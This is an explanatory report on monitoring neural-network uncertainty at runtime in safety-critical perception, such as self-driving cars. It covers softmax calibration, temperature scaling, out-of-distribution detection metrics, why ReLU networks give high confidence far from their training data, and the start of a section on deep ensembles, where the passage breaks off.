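# Measuring a neural network's uncertainty while it operates: softmax scores, deep ensembles and out-of-distribution detection

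## What runtime uncertainty monitoring is, and the terms it uses

Runtime uncertainty monitoring means estimating how reliable a neural network's outputs are while it is in use, and changing what the surrounding system does when the estimated reliability is low. It matters most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots. The network is often a classifier, which assigns an input, such as a camera picture, to one of a fixed list of classes.

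*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a picture, a task known as semantic segmentation. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in European cities with labels for a limited set of classes, such as roads, cars and people. When a tiger appeared in a scene, the network labelled it "person" with high confidence. It had no class for tigers, so it could not give a correct answer. In a car, the rest of the software would receive this output as an ordinary pedestrian detection.

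A monitor on that car would have to notice that this part of the picture, or the network's internal response to it, does not resemble the training data. It would have to do so before the path-planning software acts on the label. The car would then have to slow down, keep its distance, stop or hand control to a driver. "Person" is a fairly lucky mistake, since cars brake for people. If the label had been "road", the same failure could have sent the car straight on. The monitor does not need to identify the animal. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, advise that the response to an unknown class should not depend on a better guess at the right label.

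A runtime monitor is a component that checks inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and can reject a prediction or trigger a fallback.

### From picture to softmax score

A classifier computes its answer in stages. Successive layers turn the pixels into features, which are numbers that respond to edges and textures in the early layers and to more complex patterns in the later ones. The last layer combines the features into one raw number per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

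$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $K$ is the number of classes, and $p_i$ is the share that class $i$ receives.

A classifier with three classes, car, pedestrian and cyclist, might output logits of 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The largest, 0.844, is the softmax score, also called the model's confidence.

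Only the differences between the logits affect the result. Lowering all three logits by three, to 1, −1 and −2, gives the same 0.844, so softmax discards the overall level of the network's response. The shares also have to sum to one, whatever is in the picture. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) illustrates this with a toy network that classifies cats and dogs. Given a picture of a cactus, the network outputs 0.15 for one animal and 0.85 for the other, because it has no "neither" option. Given a picture of a cat and a dog together, it outputs 0.5 and 0.5, which looks like indecision even if it clearly detected the features of both animals. Even for ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, the formula doesn't guarantee that answers with a score of 0.85 are right 85 percent of the time.

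### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it.

Two coins illustrate the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Someone who has tossed a fair coin a hundred thousand times has almost nothing left to learn about it but still cannot predict the next toss. That uncertainty is aleatoric. The second coin has either two heads or two tails, and nobody has looked at it. Chance plays no part in how it lands, but before the first toss the sensible forecast for heads is still 0.5. That uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and a single toss removes it. Because the forecast is the same for both coins, a probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present.

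A distant figure that covers a few pixels of the car's camera image and could be a child or a bollard is like the fair coin, because thousands more pictures at that resolution would leave it just as ambiguous. The tiger is closer to the unexamined coin, since labelled pictures of tigers and a class for them would remove most of the uncertainty.

Which uncertainty counts as irreducible, or aleatoric, depends on the model and inputs being held fixed. Fakour and colleagues give an example with two classes that overlap when a model uses one measurement and separate when it uses two. Adding the second measurement lowers the aleatoric uncertainty but raises the epistemic uncertainty, because the same examples now have to cover a larger space with more empty regions. A sharper camera could do the same for the distant figure.

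Some researchers add a third kind, distributional uncertainty, for inputs that do not match the training data. Blum and colleagues cite an argument by Malinin and Gales that the other two kinds are only meaningful for inputs that do match. Fakour and colleagues instead count distributional uncertainty as part of the uncertainty in the data. The difference is partly one of classification, but it also matters in practice. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty come from models fitted to the training data, and they may not rise when the input is unfamiliar, such as an image of a tiger.

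Some authors use "statistical uncertainty" to mean only aleatoric uncertainty. Here it means all uncertainty about a prediction, as estimated from data and models.

### New light and new objects

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) explains the two main ways an input can be OOD, using the example of a vehicle that has learned to recognise cars by day. At night, cars look different but are still cars. This is covariate shift, a change in how inputs look while their labels stay valid. If a bicycle appears, the network has no class for it. This is semantic shift, the arrival of content or classes that were absent from training.

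Covariate shift has a settled formal definition. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change in P(X), the distribution of inputs X, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given the input, stays as it was in training.

Wang and colleagues describe semantic shift as a change in the attributes of a picture that determine its class, and covariate shift as a change in attributes, such as brightness, that can vary without affecting the class. This works better than their earlier definition of semantic shift in the same paper, in which P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same. The earlier definition does not fit the bicycle, which changes what the camera records. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, also notes that a shift in the labels naturally brings a shift in the inputs.

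Authors also use these terms differently. Ferreira and colleagues call a new class a "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for unusual members of known classes, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats seen by a pedestrian detector trained in summer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides semantic shift into label shift, such as when a new class appears, and concept shift, where the definition of an existing class changes.

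The distinction affects how the vehicle should respond. Ferreira and colleagues note that removing noise, adjusting the sensor or switching to a backup sensor may restore a usable answer after covariate shift. Cleaning up the image doesn't help with an object that belongs to none of the network's classes. Designers want a network to be robust to covariate shift and also want to detect it, and Wang and colleagues point out that these goals are in tension. For example, an alarm every evening at dusk is of little use if the network still recognises cars then.

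### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

An OOD detector gives each input a single number, the OOD score, and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. In this report, a higher score means a more suspicious input. The simplest detectors can use a low softmax score as the warning sign. Lowering the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

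The same kind of score can do well on one test and badly on another. Wang and colleagues tested the softmax score on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object and animal, and measured an AUROC of 0.94 for telling those pictures from photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, they measured 0.65, not far above guessing, for telling the original pictures from copies degraded by noise, blur or simulated weather. These degraded copies are closer than the house numbers to what a dirty lens produces.

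FPR95 is measured at one threshold, the one at which the detector accepts 95 percent of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better. Suppose the detector receives 1,000 ordinary pictures and 100 pictures of strange objects. At this threshold it accepts 950 of the ordinary ones. If it also accepts 30 of the strange ones, FPR95 is 30 percent. The 50 ordinary pictures it rejects are false alarms. On a camera that takes ten pictures a second, a 5 percent false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average, so a car could hardly brake every time the detector flags a picture.

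Some benchmarks use FPR95 the other way round. Blum and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95 percent of anomalous pixels and report the share of ordinary pixels flagged by mistake. Because anomalies are rare, they rank detectors mainly by average precision, which reflects how many of the flagged pixels are anomalous. Their Static dataset, made by pasting foreign objects into Cityscapes pictures, has about 45 million anomalous pixels and 1.8 billion ordinary ones. At that ratio, a detector that flags 90 percent of the anomalous pixels and 5 percent of the ordinary ones would still produce more than two false flags for every correct one.

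In 2019 Blum and colleagues concluded that none of the methods they tested was accurate enough for safety-critical use. Results on their benchmark have improved a great deal since. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports average precision of about 95 percent on the Static set and 93 percent on Lost & Found, which consists of real photographs of small objects on the road. The corresponding false-positive rates are 0.27 and 0.06 percent. These are the developers' own figures for unfamiliar objects in pictures from one camera setup, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would handle glare or a failing sensor.

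### Why testing before deployment leaves a gap

Ferreira and colleagues give several reasons why engineers cannot find all such failures before a car reaches the road. A network learns from examples, so there is no complete specification to test it against, and its inner workings are hard to trace. There are far too many possible camera pictures to cover, even within the operational design domain, the written set of conditions in which the car is meant to work. The network's confidence can also be high when its output is wrong, so confidence cannot serve as the warning without further checks.

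Standard tests usually rest on what Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that training, test and runtime data all come from the same distribution. If the training set has no photographs of tigers, the test set probably has none either, so even a near-perfect test result doesn't show how the network will handle tigers. Conditions also change after release. Cameras blur, sensor mountings degrade, rain falls harder than the designers anticipated, or someone imports a car designed for US roads into the UK. Hodge and colleagues therefore want the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, to include evidence that the system will keep operating safely for as long as it is in service.

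Safety monitors are older than neural networks, but traditional ones often assume that their sensor readings are correct. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures directly. No equally simple rule exists when a network has to determine from camera images whether a person is present. The monitor then has to assess whether the network's perception is reliable, and uncertainty estimates are one way to do that.

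Such a monitor can also fail or give its warning too late. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, may fail to detect reduced visibility and alert the driver in time to respond. The investigation includes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, according to the passage quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the system did not detect the impaired visibility, or did not give an alert, until immediately before the crash. The investigation is not a finding of a defect. The conditions under investigation, such as sun glare, fog and dust, are everyday examples of covariate shift.

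### Four separate questions

Calibration, disagreement, unfamiliarity and error are easily confused. Scores are calibrated if, for example, about 90 percent of the answers with a score near 0.9 are correct. Models disagree when several networks trained separately on the same task give different answers for the same picture. An input is unfamiliar when it is unlike the training data. Calibration describes a collection of predictions, so it cannot show whether any single one is right. Disagreement and unfamiliarity can be estimated for each picture, but neither is the same as error. A network may label a car correctly in strange evening light, and several networks may agree on a wrong label for an ordinary daytime scene. Ferreira and colleagues likewise point out that OOD data is not always dangerous and in-distribution data is not always safe, and they would judge monitors by how well they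 catch incorrect predictions. A car on the road has no true label to compare with its prediction, so its monitor has to infer errors from other signs.

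## Why softmax scores are poor estimates of uncertainty

The way classifiers are trained gives some reason to read a softmax score as a probability. For each labelled picture, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability is 0.5, 0.11 if it is 0.9, and zero if it is 1. The average penalty over many pictures is the negative log-likelihood, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that with unlimited data, the model that minimizes this loss would be perfectly calibrated. But real training sets are limited and networks can fit them too closely, so the score can be too high or too low even on familiar pictures. Even with unlimited data, the guarantee would cover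 only pictures from the training distribution, and training constrains the score very little on unfamiliar ones.

### What softmax discards

Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 and logits of 102, 101 and 100 both give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that softmax is not invertible, so the original logits cannot be recovered from the probabilities. A picture that produces a weak response for every class can therefore have the same softmax output as one that produces a strong response for every class.

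Since the shares must sum to one, the score also has a lower limit. It can't fall below 0.333 with three classes or below 0.5 with two, even if the picture fits none of the classes.

Multiplying the logits by a constant changes the softmax score, although adding a constant to all of them does not. Halving the logits 2, 1 and 0 lowers the score from 0.665 to 0.506, and multiplying them by five raises it to 0.993. The most common method for correcting softmax scores relies on this sensitivity to scale. The same sensitivity explains why the score can approach one on inputs unlike anything in the training data.

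### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the softmax score. In words, the accuracy at each score must equal the score.

Nobody can check this directly for every value of $p$, because a test set contains very few pictures with exactly the same score. Researchers instead sort the predictions into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the accuracy there. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

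$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average score in that bin. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

| Scores in the bin | Predictions | Average score | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
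| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.95 | 616 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.074. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low. In the example they are too high in every bin, so the network is overconfident. *LiST* (2026) describes a signed version that leaves out the absolute value, so positive results indicate overconfidence and negative ones underconfidence.

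Binning can also hide errors. If half of the scores in the top bin were 0.1 too high and the other half 0.1 too low, the errors would cancel and the bin would add nothing to the ECE. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues, who found that ECE tends to understate miscalibration for similar reasons. Research groups also choose different numbers and types of bins, so small differences between their results mean little.

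A low ECE doesn't make a score useful to a runtime monitor. The network in the example is right 781 times in 1,000. If it gave every picture a score of 0.781, its ECE would be zero, but the score would not show which pictures to distrust. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about a classifier with a constant output. A monitor needs the errors to be concentrated among the low scores. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) treats this property as logically independent of calibration, so engineers have to test for both.

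### How training made networks overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on tasks with two classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the networks then in use. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.049 for LeNet and 0.165 for the ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. Most of the combinations of network and data set they tested had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

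To look for causes, they varied the design of the networks. ECE rose when they made a ResNet deeper or wider, and when they added batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range during training. ECE fell as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued to fall with further increases after accuracy had stopped improving. They do not claim to have shown that any of these factors causes the changes in ECE.

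One possible explanation for this overconfidence is the training loss. Once a network labels almost every training picture correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its scores on those pictures. Raising the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, cuts the loss on a picture from 0.105 to 0.010. Higher scores increase the loss on wrong answers, but hardly any of those are left in the training set. The network still makes mistakes on new pictures, so the higher scores are not justified there.

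One of their CIFAR-100 training runs is consistent with this explanation. Late in the run, the negative log-likelihood on test images got worse while the error rate fell from 29 to 27 percent. An engineer who selected the network by accuracy alone would have kept the later version, even though its probabilities were worse.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects the scores after training by dividing every logit by a single positive number, the temperature $T$, before applying softmax. A temperature above one brings the probabilities closer together, and a temperature below one pushes them apart. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives a softmax score of 0.506, a temperature of 1 leaves it at 0.665, and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.867.

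To choose the temperature, engineers need a calibration set of labelled pictures that they did not use to train the network. They run the network on these pictures and, without changing its weights, search for the temperature that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood. The search takes a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro show that there is a single best temperature if the network gets at least one of the calibration pictures wrong.

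If the network classifies every example in the calibration set correctly, the loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes the score of each predicted class towards one. This could happen just because the calibration set is too small, and temperature scaling would then make the network more overconfident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by not allowing temperatures below one.

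Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013. They also tried matrix scaling, which mixes the logits using a full table of adjustable weights. With 100 classes, it has about 10,000 parameters, and it fitted the calibration set so closely that the ECE on test pictures rose to 0.255. The much better result from adjusting a single number suggests that most of the error was general overconfidence.

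The method can't recover the logits' overall level, which softmax discards. Mattei and Loureiro show that it gives the same result whether it starts from the logits or the probabilities. With two classes, it also can't change which pictures have the lowest scores, so a monitor that rejects the lowest-scoring 10 percent would reject the same pictures with or without it.

Guo and colleagues also assume that the calibration and test pictures come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted to ordinary European street scenes therefore has no particular justification for a street scene with a tiger in it.

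### Newer networks

Minderer and colleagues revisited these findings with 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several of the most accurate families were also well calibrated, including the Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies a design from language models to images. Within most families, larger networks still had a somewhat higher ECE, but they also made fewer mistakes.

Minderer and colleagues found that the amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. They compared versions of one ResNet-based network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Neither model size nor pretraining fully explained the differences between model families, so they suspect that architecture plays an important part.

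Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different problem in later networks, whose scores were too low. They tested three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, alongside older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 percent of the time but had an ECE of 0.094. If its scores were too low in every bin, they averaged about 0.77. ViT was less accurate, at 81.8 percent, but had an ECE of only 0.038.

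Two medical studies also report underconfidence. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) covers two networks that classify brain scans. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) covers three networks that classify cervical cell samples. The table lists some of their results alongside the earlier ones.

| Source | Network and pictures | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Scores before scaling |
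| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | Too high |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 0.094 | 0.016 | Too low |
| *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* | ViT-B/16, brain scans | 0.066 | 0.020 | Too low |
| *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* | ResNet-50, brain scans | 0.072 | 0.016 | Too low |
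| *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* | Swin-Tiny, cervical cells | 0.073 | 0.004 | Too low |
| *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* | DenseNet121, cervical cells | 0.083 | 0.013 | Too low |

Together, the ImageNet and medical measurements show that "neural networks are overconfident" is no longer a safe general rule, though the medical results are weak evidence about cameras on cars. Even the ranking of architectures changes with the data. On four sets of biomedical pictures, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small repeated filters, were consistently better calibrated than transformers. Engineers have to measure whether each network is overconfident or underconfident, and by how much, on each kind of picture.

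The correction also depends on whether the scores are too high or too low. The best temperature for the brain-scan networks averaged 0.62, which would raise the 0.665 in the earlier example to about 0.81. A rule against temperatures below one would have prevented this correction. Hekler and colleagues suggest that cautious scores may be preferable in medicine, but in a car, scores that are too low can cause unnecessary alarms if the monitor uses a fixed threshold.

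All these ECE figures are averages over pictures that resemble the training data. Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration could even make the scores worse on severely degraded pictures.

### Why the score can approach one far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a very common type, give scores close to one on inputs sufficiently far from anything they were trained on. A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero.

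A toy network with one input, $x$, and two classes shows how this happens. Let the logit for class A be 2 × max(0, $x$ − 1) and the logit for class B be max(0, $x$). Beyond $x$ = 1, both logits are straight lines, and A's logit minus B's is $x$ − 2. The softmax score for A is therefore 0.5 at $x$ = 2, 0.73 at $x$ = 3 and 0.9997 at $x$ = 10. If all the training data lay between 0 and 3, none of it would support the score at 10, which is high only because the logits continue along the same straight lines beyond the data.

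The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. The whole network then has the form $f(x) = Vx + a$, where $V$ is a table of weights with one row per class and $a$ is a list of constants.

2. The on-off patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. The network is linear within each region and may bend at the borders.

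3. Take any input $x$ and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and later re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

4. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for that class and $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is the sum of the products of its weights with the input's numbers. The class with the largest such sum, $k^*$, eventually has the largest logit, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.

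5. Softmax turns these growing leads into a score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-\left(\alpha \langle v_{k^*} - v_l,\, x \rangle + a_{k^*} - a_l\right)}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, so the score approaches one.

If the constants are zero and the logits in the last region are 2, 1 and 0, multiplying the input by five gives logits of 10, 5 and 0 and a score of 0.993. Multiplying the input by ten gives a score of 0.99995.

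The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers and the usual forms of pooling, as long as the output layer is linear. It requires that no two classes have identical rows in $V$ in any region. The toy network breaks this condition for negative $x$, where both logits are zero and the score stays at 0.5 however far $x$ moves. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, since they can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it. The theorem also holds only for "almost any" input, because two classes can tie exactly along a few directions.

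Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature slows the growth of the top logit's lead over the others but doesn't limit it. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose units respond less as an input moves away from the training examples. Far from the data, all their logits approach zero, so the classes get nearly equal probabilities.

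The theorem doesn't cover some newer designs. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded, so the score can't come arbitrarily close to one. The score can still be very high, because a logit only 10 higher than those of two other classes already gives 0.9999. Batch normalisation doesn't provide the same protection, since it bounds the logits for the training pictures but not necessarily for others.

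Rashid and colleagues propose an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, which gives the network the "neither" option that softmax lacks. They compute its logit from the squares of the network's final features, so it grows faster than the ordinary logits far from the training data, and the extra class receives most of the probability there. This guarantee also covers only distant inputs. For unfamiliar pictures closer to the training data, the extra class depends on examples of OOD pictures supplied during training.

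### From the theorem to real pictures

Camera images have a limited range of brightness. If black is 0 and white is 1, an image multiplied by ten is no longer valid. Hein and colleagues state that the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason.

They tested whether the same construction could produce high scores within the valid range. They generated images of random noise and scaled each one up until the network's score reached 0.999. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they moved the scaled images back into the valid range, between 98.7 and 99.9 percent of them still scored above 0.95, depending on which of the four data sets was used.

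Unmodified noise did not always produce high softmax scores. The digit network's average score on it was 0.46, compared with 0.99 on its own test digits. But when Hein and colleagues searched near each noise picture for small changes that raised the score, all four networks averaged 1.000 on the altered pictures, which still looked like noise.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already produced such pictures in 2015, and they became known as fooling images. People cannot recognise them as anything, but a network assigns them to a class with high confidence. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) describes the technique as a pattern generator tuned by an evolutionary algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies its best candidates and keeps the improvements. Fooling images and altered noise show that a network can give meaningless pictures very high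 scores, but because researchers searched for these pictures deliberately, they don't show how often a car's camera would record one.

Hein and colleagues also tried to fix the problem through training. They added noise images to the training set, altered them to raise the network's score as far as possible, and trained the network to give all classes equal probability on them. For the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the average score on altered noise from 1.000 to 0.112 without reducing accuracy. But the average score stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100 pictures, which show classes the network was not trained on. Such pictures are much closer than noise to what a road camera would record.

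### Why the score still works fairly well

Pearce and colleagues found that, in published tests on a range of data sets and networks, detectors of unfamiliar inputs based on softmax scores had an AUROC of 75 to 99 percent. If the scores carried no information about unfamiliar inputs, the AUROC would be 50 percent, no better than guessing, so these results are hard to reconcile with the strongest criticisms of softmax. Methods designed specifically to capture uncertainty usually added only 1 to 5 points. Pearce and colleagues give two reasons why an ordinary classifier does this well.

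One reason is the way training arranges the boundaries between classes. The last layer represents each picture as a list of final features, $z$, and each class has a list of weights, $w_i$. Both can be drawn as arrows. A class's logit depends on their lengths and on the angle $\theta_i$ between them:

$$z_i = \|w_i\| \, \|z\| \cos \theta_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. Pearce and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, training does best when the class arrows have equal lengths and point as far away from each other as possible. With three classes they lie 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel. The training pictures of each class form a tight cluster far out along one spoke. This leaves a large area of low scores around the hub and along the boundaries between the spokes, where the features of unfamiliar pictures can fall. When they measured real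 networks, Pearce and colleagues found roughly this arrangement, although related classes such as dog breeds pointed in somewhat similar directions.

They also tested whether the arrangement matters by fixing the class arrows of a small network in various positions and training the rest of it to recognise three handwritten digits. Every version labelled about 99.5 percent of test digits correctly, but only the version with evenly spread arrows and a version that learned its own arrangement were good at separating digits from pictures of clothing.

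The other reason is that training tunes the deep layers to respond to features that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar picture usually has fewer of these features or has them in unusual combinations, so its feature arrow tends to be shorter or to point between the class arrows. Both lower the score when the class arrows are evenly spread. For example, with three evenly spread class arrows of length 1, a feature arrow of length 5 that points straight along one of them gives a score of 0.999. If its length falls to 1, the score falls to 0.69. If its length stays at 5 but it points halfway between two class arrows, the score is 0.50.

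Pearce and colleagues tested the filtering idea with a network trained on images of digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-or-white pixels. They fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest scores were noisy but had features that resembled the predicted digits. There would have been no reason to expect this resemblance if the network had been extrapolating blindly.

This does not contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, which describes what happens to magnified inputs. Pearce and colleagues agree that magnification raises the score. They argue that diagrams with two input dimensions make this kind of outlier seem more typical than it is, because there are few other ways to be an outlier in two dimensions. Real pictures have a fixed brightness range and enough detail for the filters to work on.

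### Overlapping features

Pearce and colleagues point to feature overlap, rather than extrapolation, as the main reason for the remaining failures. Feature overlap occurs when a deep network turns a familiar picture and an unfamiliar one into the same final features. A network that discards information irrelevant to its own classes may also discard what distinguishes an unfamiliar object from them. If a tiger and a person produced the same final features, any score computed from those features would also be the same.

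Pearce and colleagues compared the two causes, extrapolation and feature overlap, by training a ResNet-18 on each of five sets of small pictures and using the other four sets as unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy, which reflects how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an average AUROC of 88.4 percent. They then replaced it with a density score, which measures how common a picture's final features were in the training data. This score should catch extrapolation, because features far beyond a cluster are rare in training even if softmax gives them a high score. It reached 92.6 percent. They attribute the 4.2-point improvement to extrapolation and the remaining 7.4 points below 100 to feature overlap.

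This division is only approximate. The 7.4 points are whatever the density score did not detect, so any weakness in that score also counts as overlap. The 4.2 points include cases in which ordinary training pictures were ambiguous and low scores were appropriate. The balance also varied widely between networks. Overlap accounted for 17.5 points and extrapolation for 2.0 in the network trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.5 and 9.7 in the one trained on pictures of clothing.

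If the cause is extrapolation, a different score computed from the same features may fix it, but fixing overlap requires different features. Pearce and colleagues repeated the test with networks first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The density score then separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures almost perfectly, and even the plain softmax score averaged 99.0 percent. However, the five data sets in this test, which included satellite pictures, pets and bean plants, were very different from each other, so the task was probably much easier than spotting a strange object in a street.

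Pearce and colleagues note that they tested unrelated data sets, with no inputs designed to deceive the network, and chose tasks with little ambiguity between classes. The low ambiguity matters because a softmax score combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one number. They cite an experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues, who added ambiguous digits to the training set. Many familiar pictures then warranted low scores, which made unfamiliar ones harder to detect. Softmax scores reached an AUROC of 84.0 percent, compared with 97.7 percent for an ensemble of networks.

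### What a monitor can take from the score

A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still miss most unfamiliar pictures. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave pictures of house numbers an average score of 0.80, compared with 0.95 for its own test pictures. Its AUROC for telling them apart was 85 percent, but its FPR95 was 78 percent, which means that it accepted most of the house numbers. Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 94 percent on the same two data sets, which shows how much such results depend on the network.

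A low softmax score is a good reason for caution, and it requires no extra computation. A high score is evidence that the answer is right only if the picture resembles those used to check the calibration, and the score doesn't show whether it does. A monitor that reads only the softmax output can't distinguish two pictures that produce the same output. To do so, it must also use the logits, the network's inner features, the picture itself or other networks trained on the same task.

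## How a deep ensemble is built and read

A deep ensemble consists of several networks that learn the same task separately, each from its own random starting weights. The monitor runs every picture through all of them and averages their predictions. Unlike a single network's softmax score, disagreement among the networks shows that the training data did not determine what the answer should be.

Engineers had long combined networks to gain accuracy, for example in contests on ImageNet. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, tested whether the same approach would also give good estimates of uncertainty. Their recipe has five steps:

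1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule.
2. Create several networks of the same design and give each one random starting weights. The default number is five.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, in its own random order. The networks never interact, so they can train at the same time on different machines.
4. Optionally, add adversarial examples to the training.
5. To make a prediction, run the input through every network and average the probabilities.

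Five networks need about five times the computation and memory of one, both in training and in use. If the car's camera takes ten pictures a second, the car's computer has to run a network fifty times a second.

### The loss and the optional step

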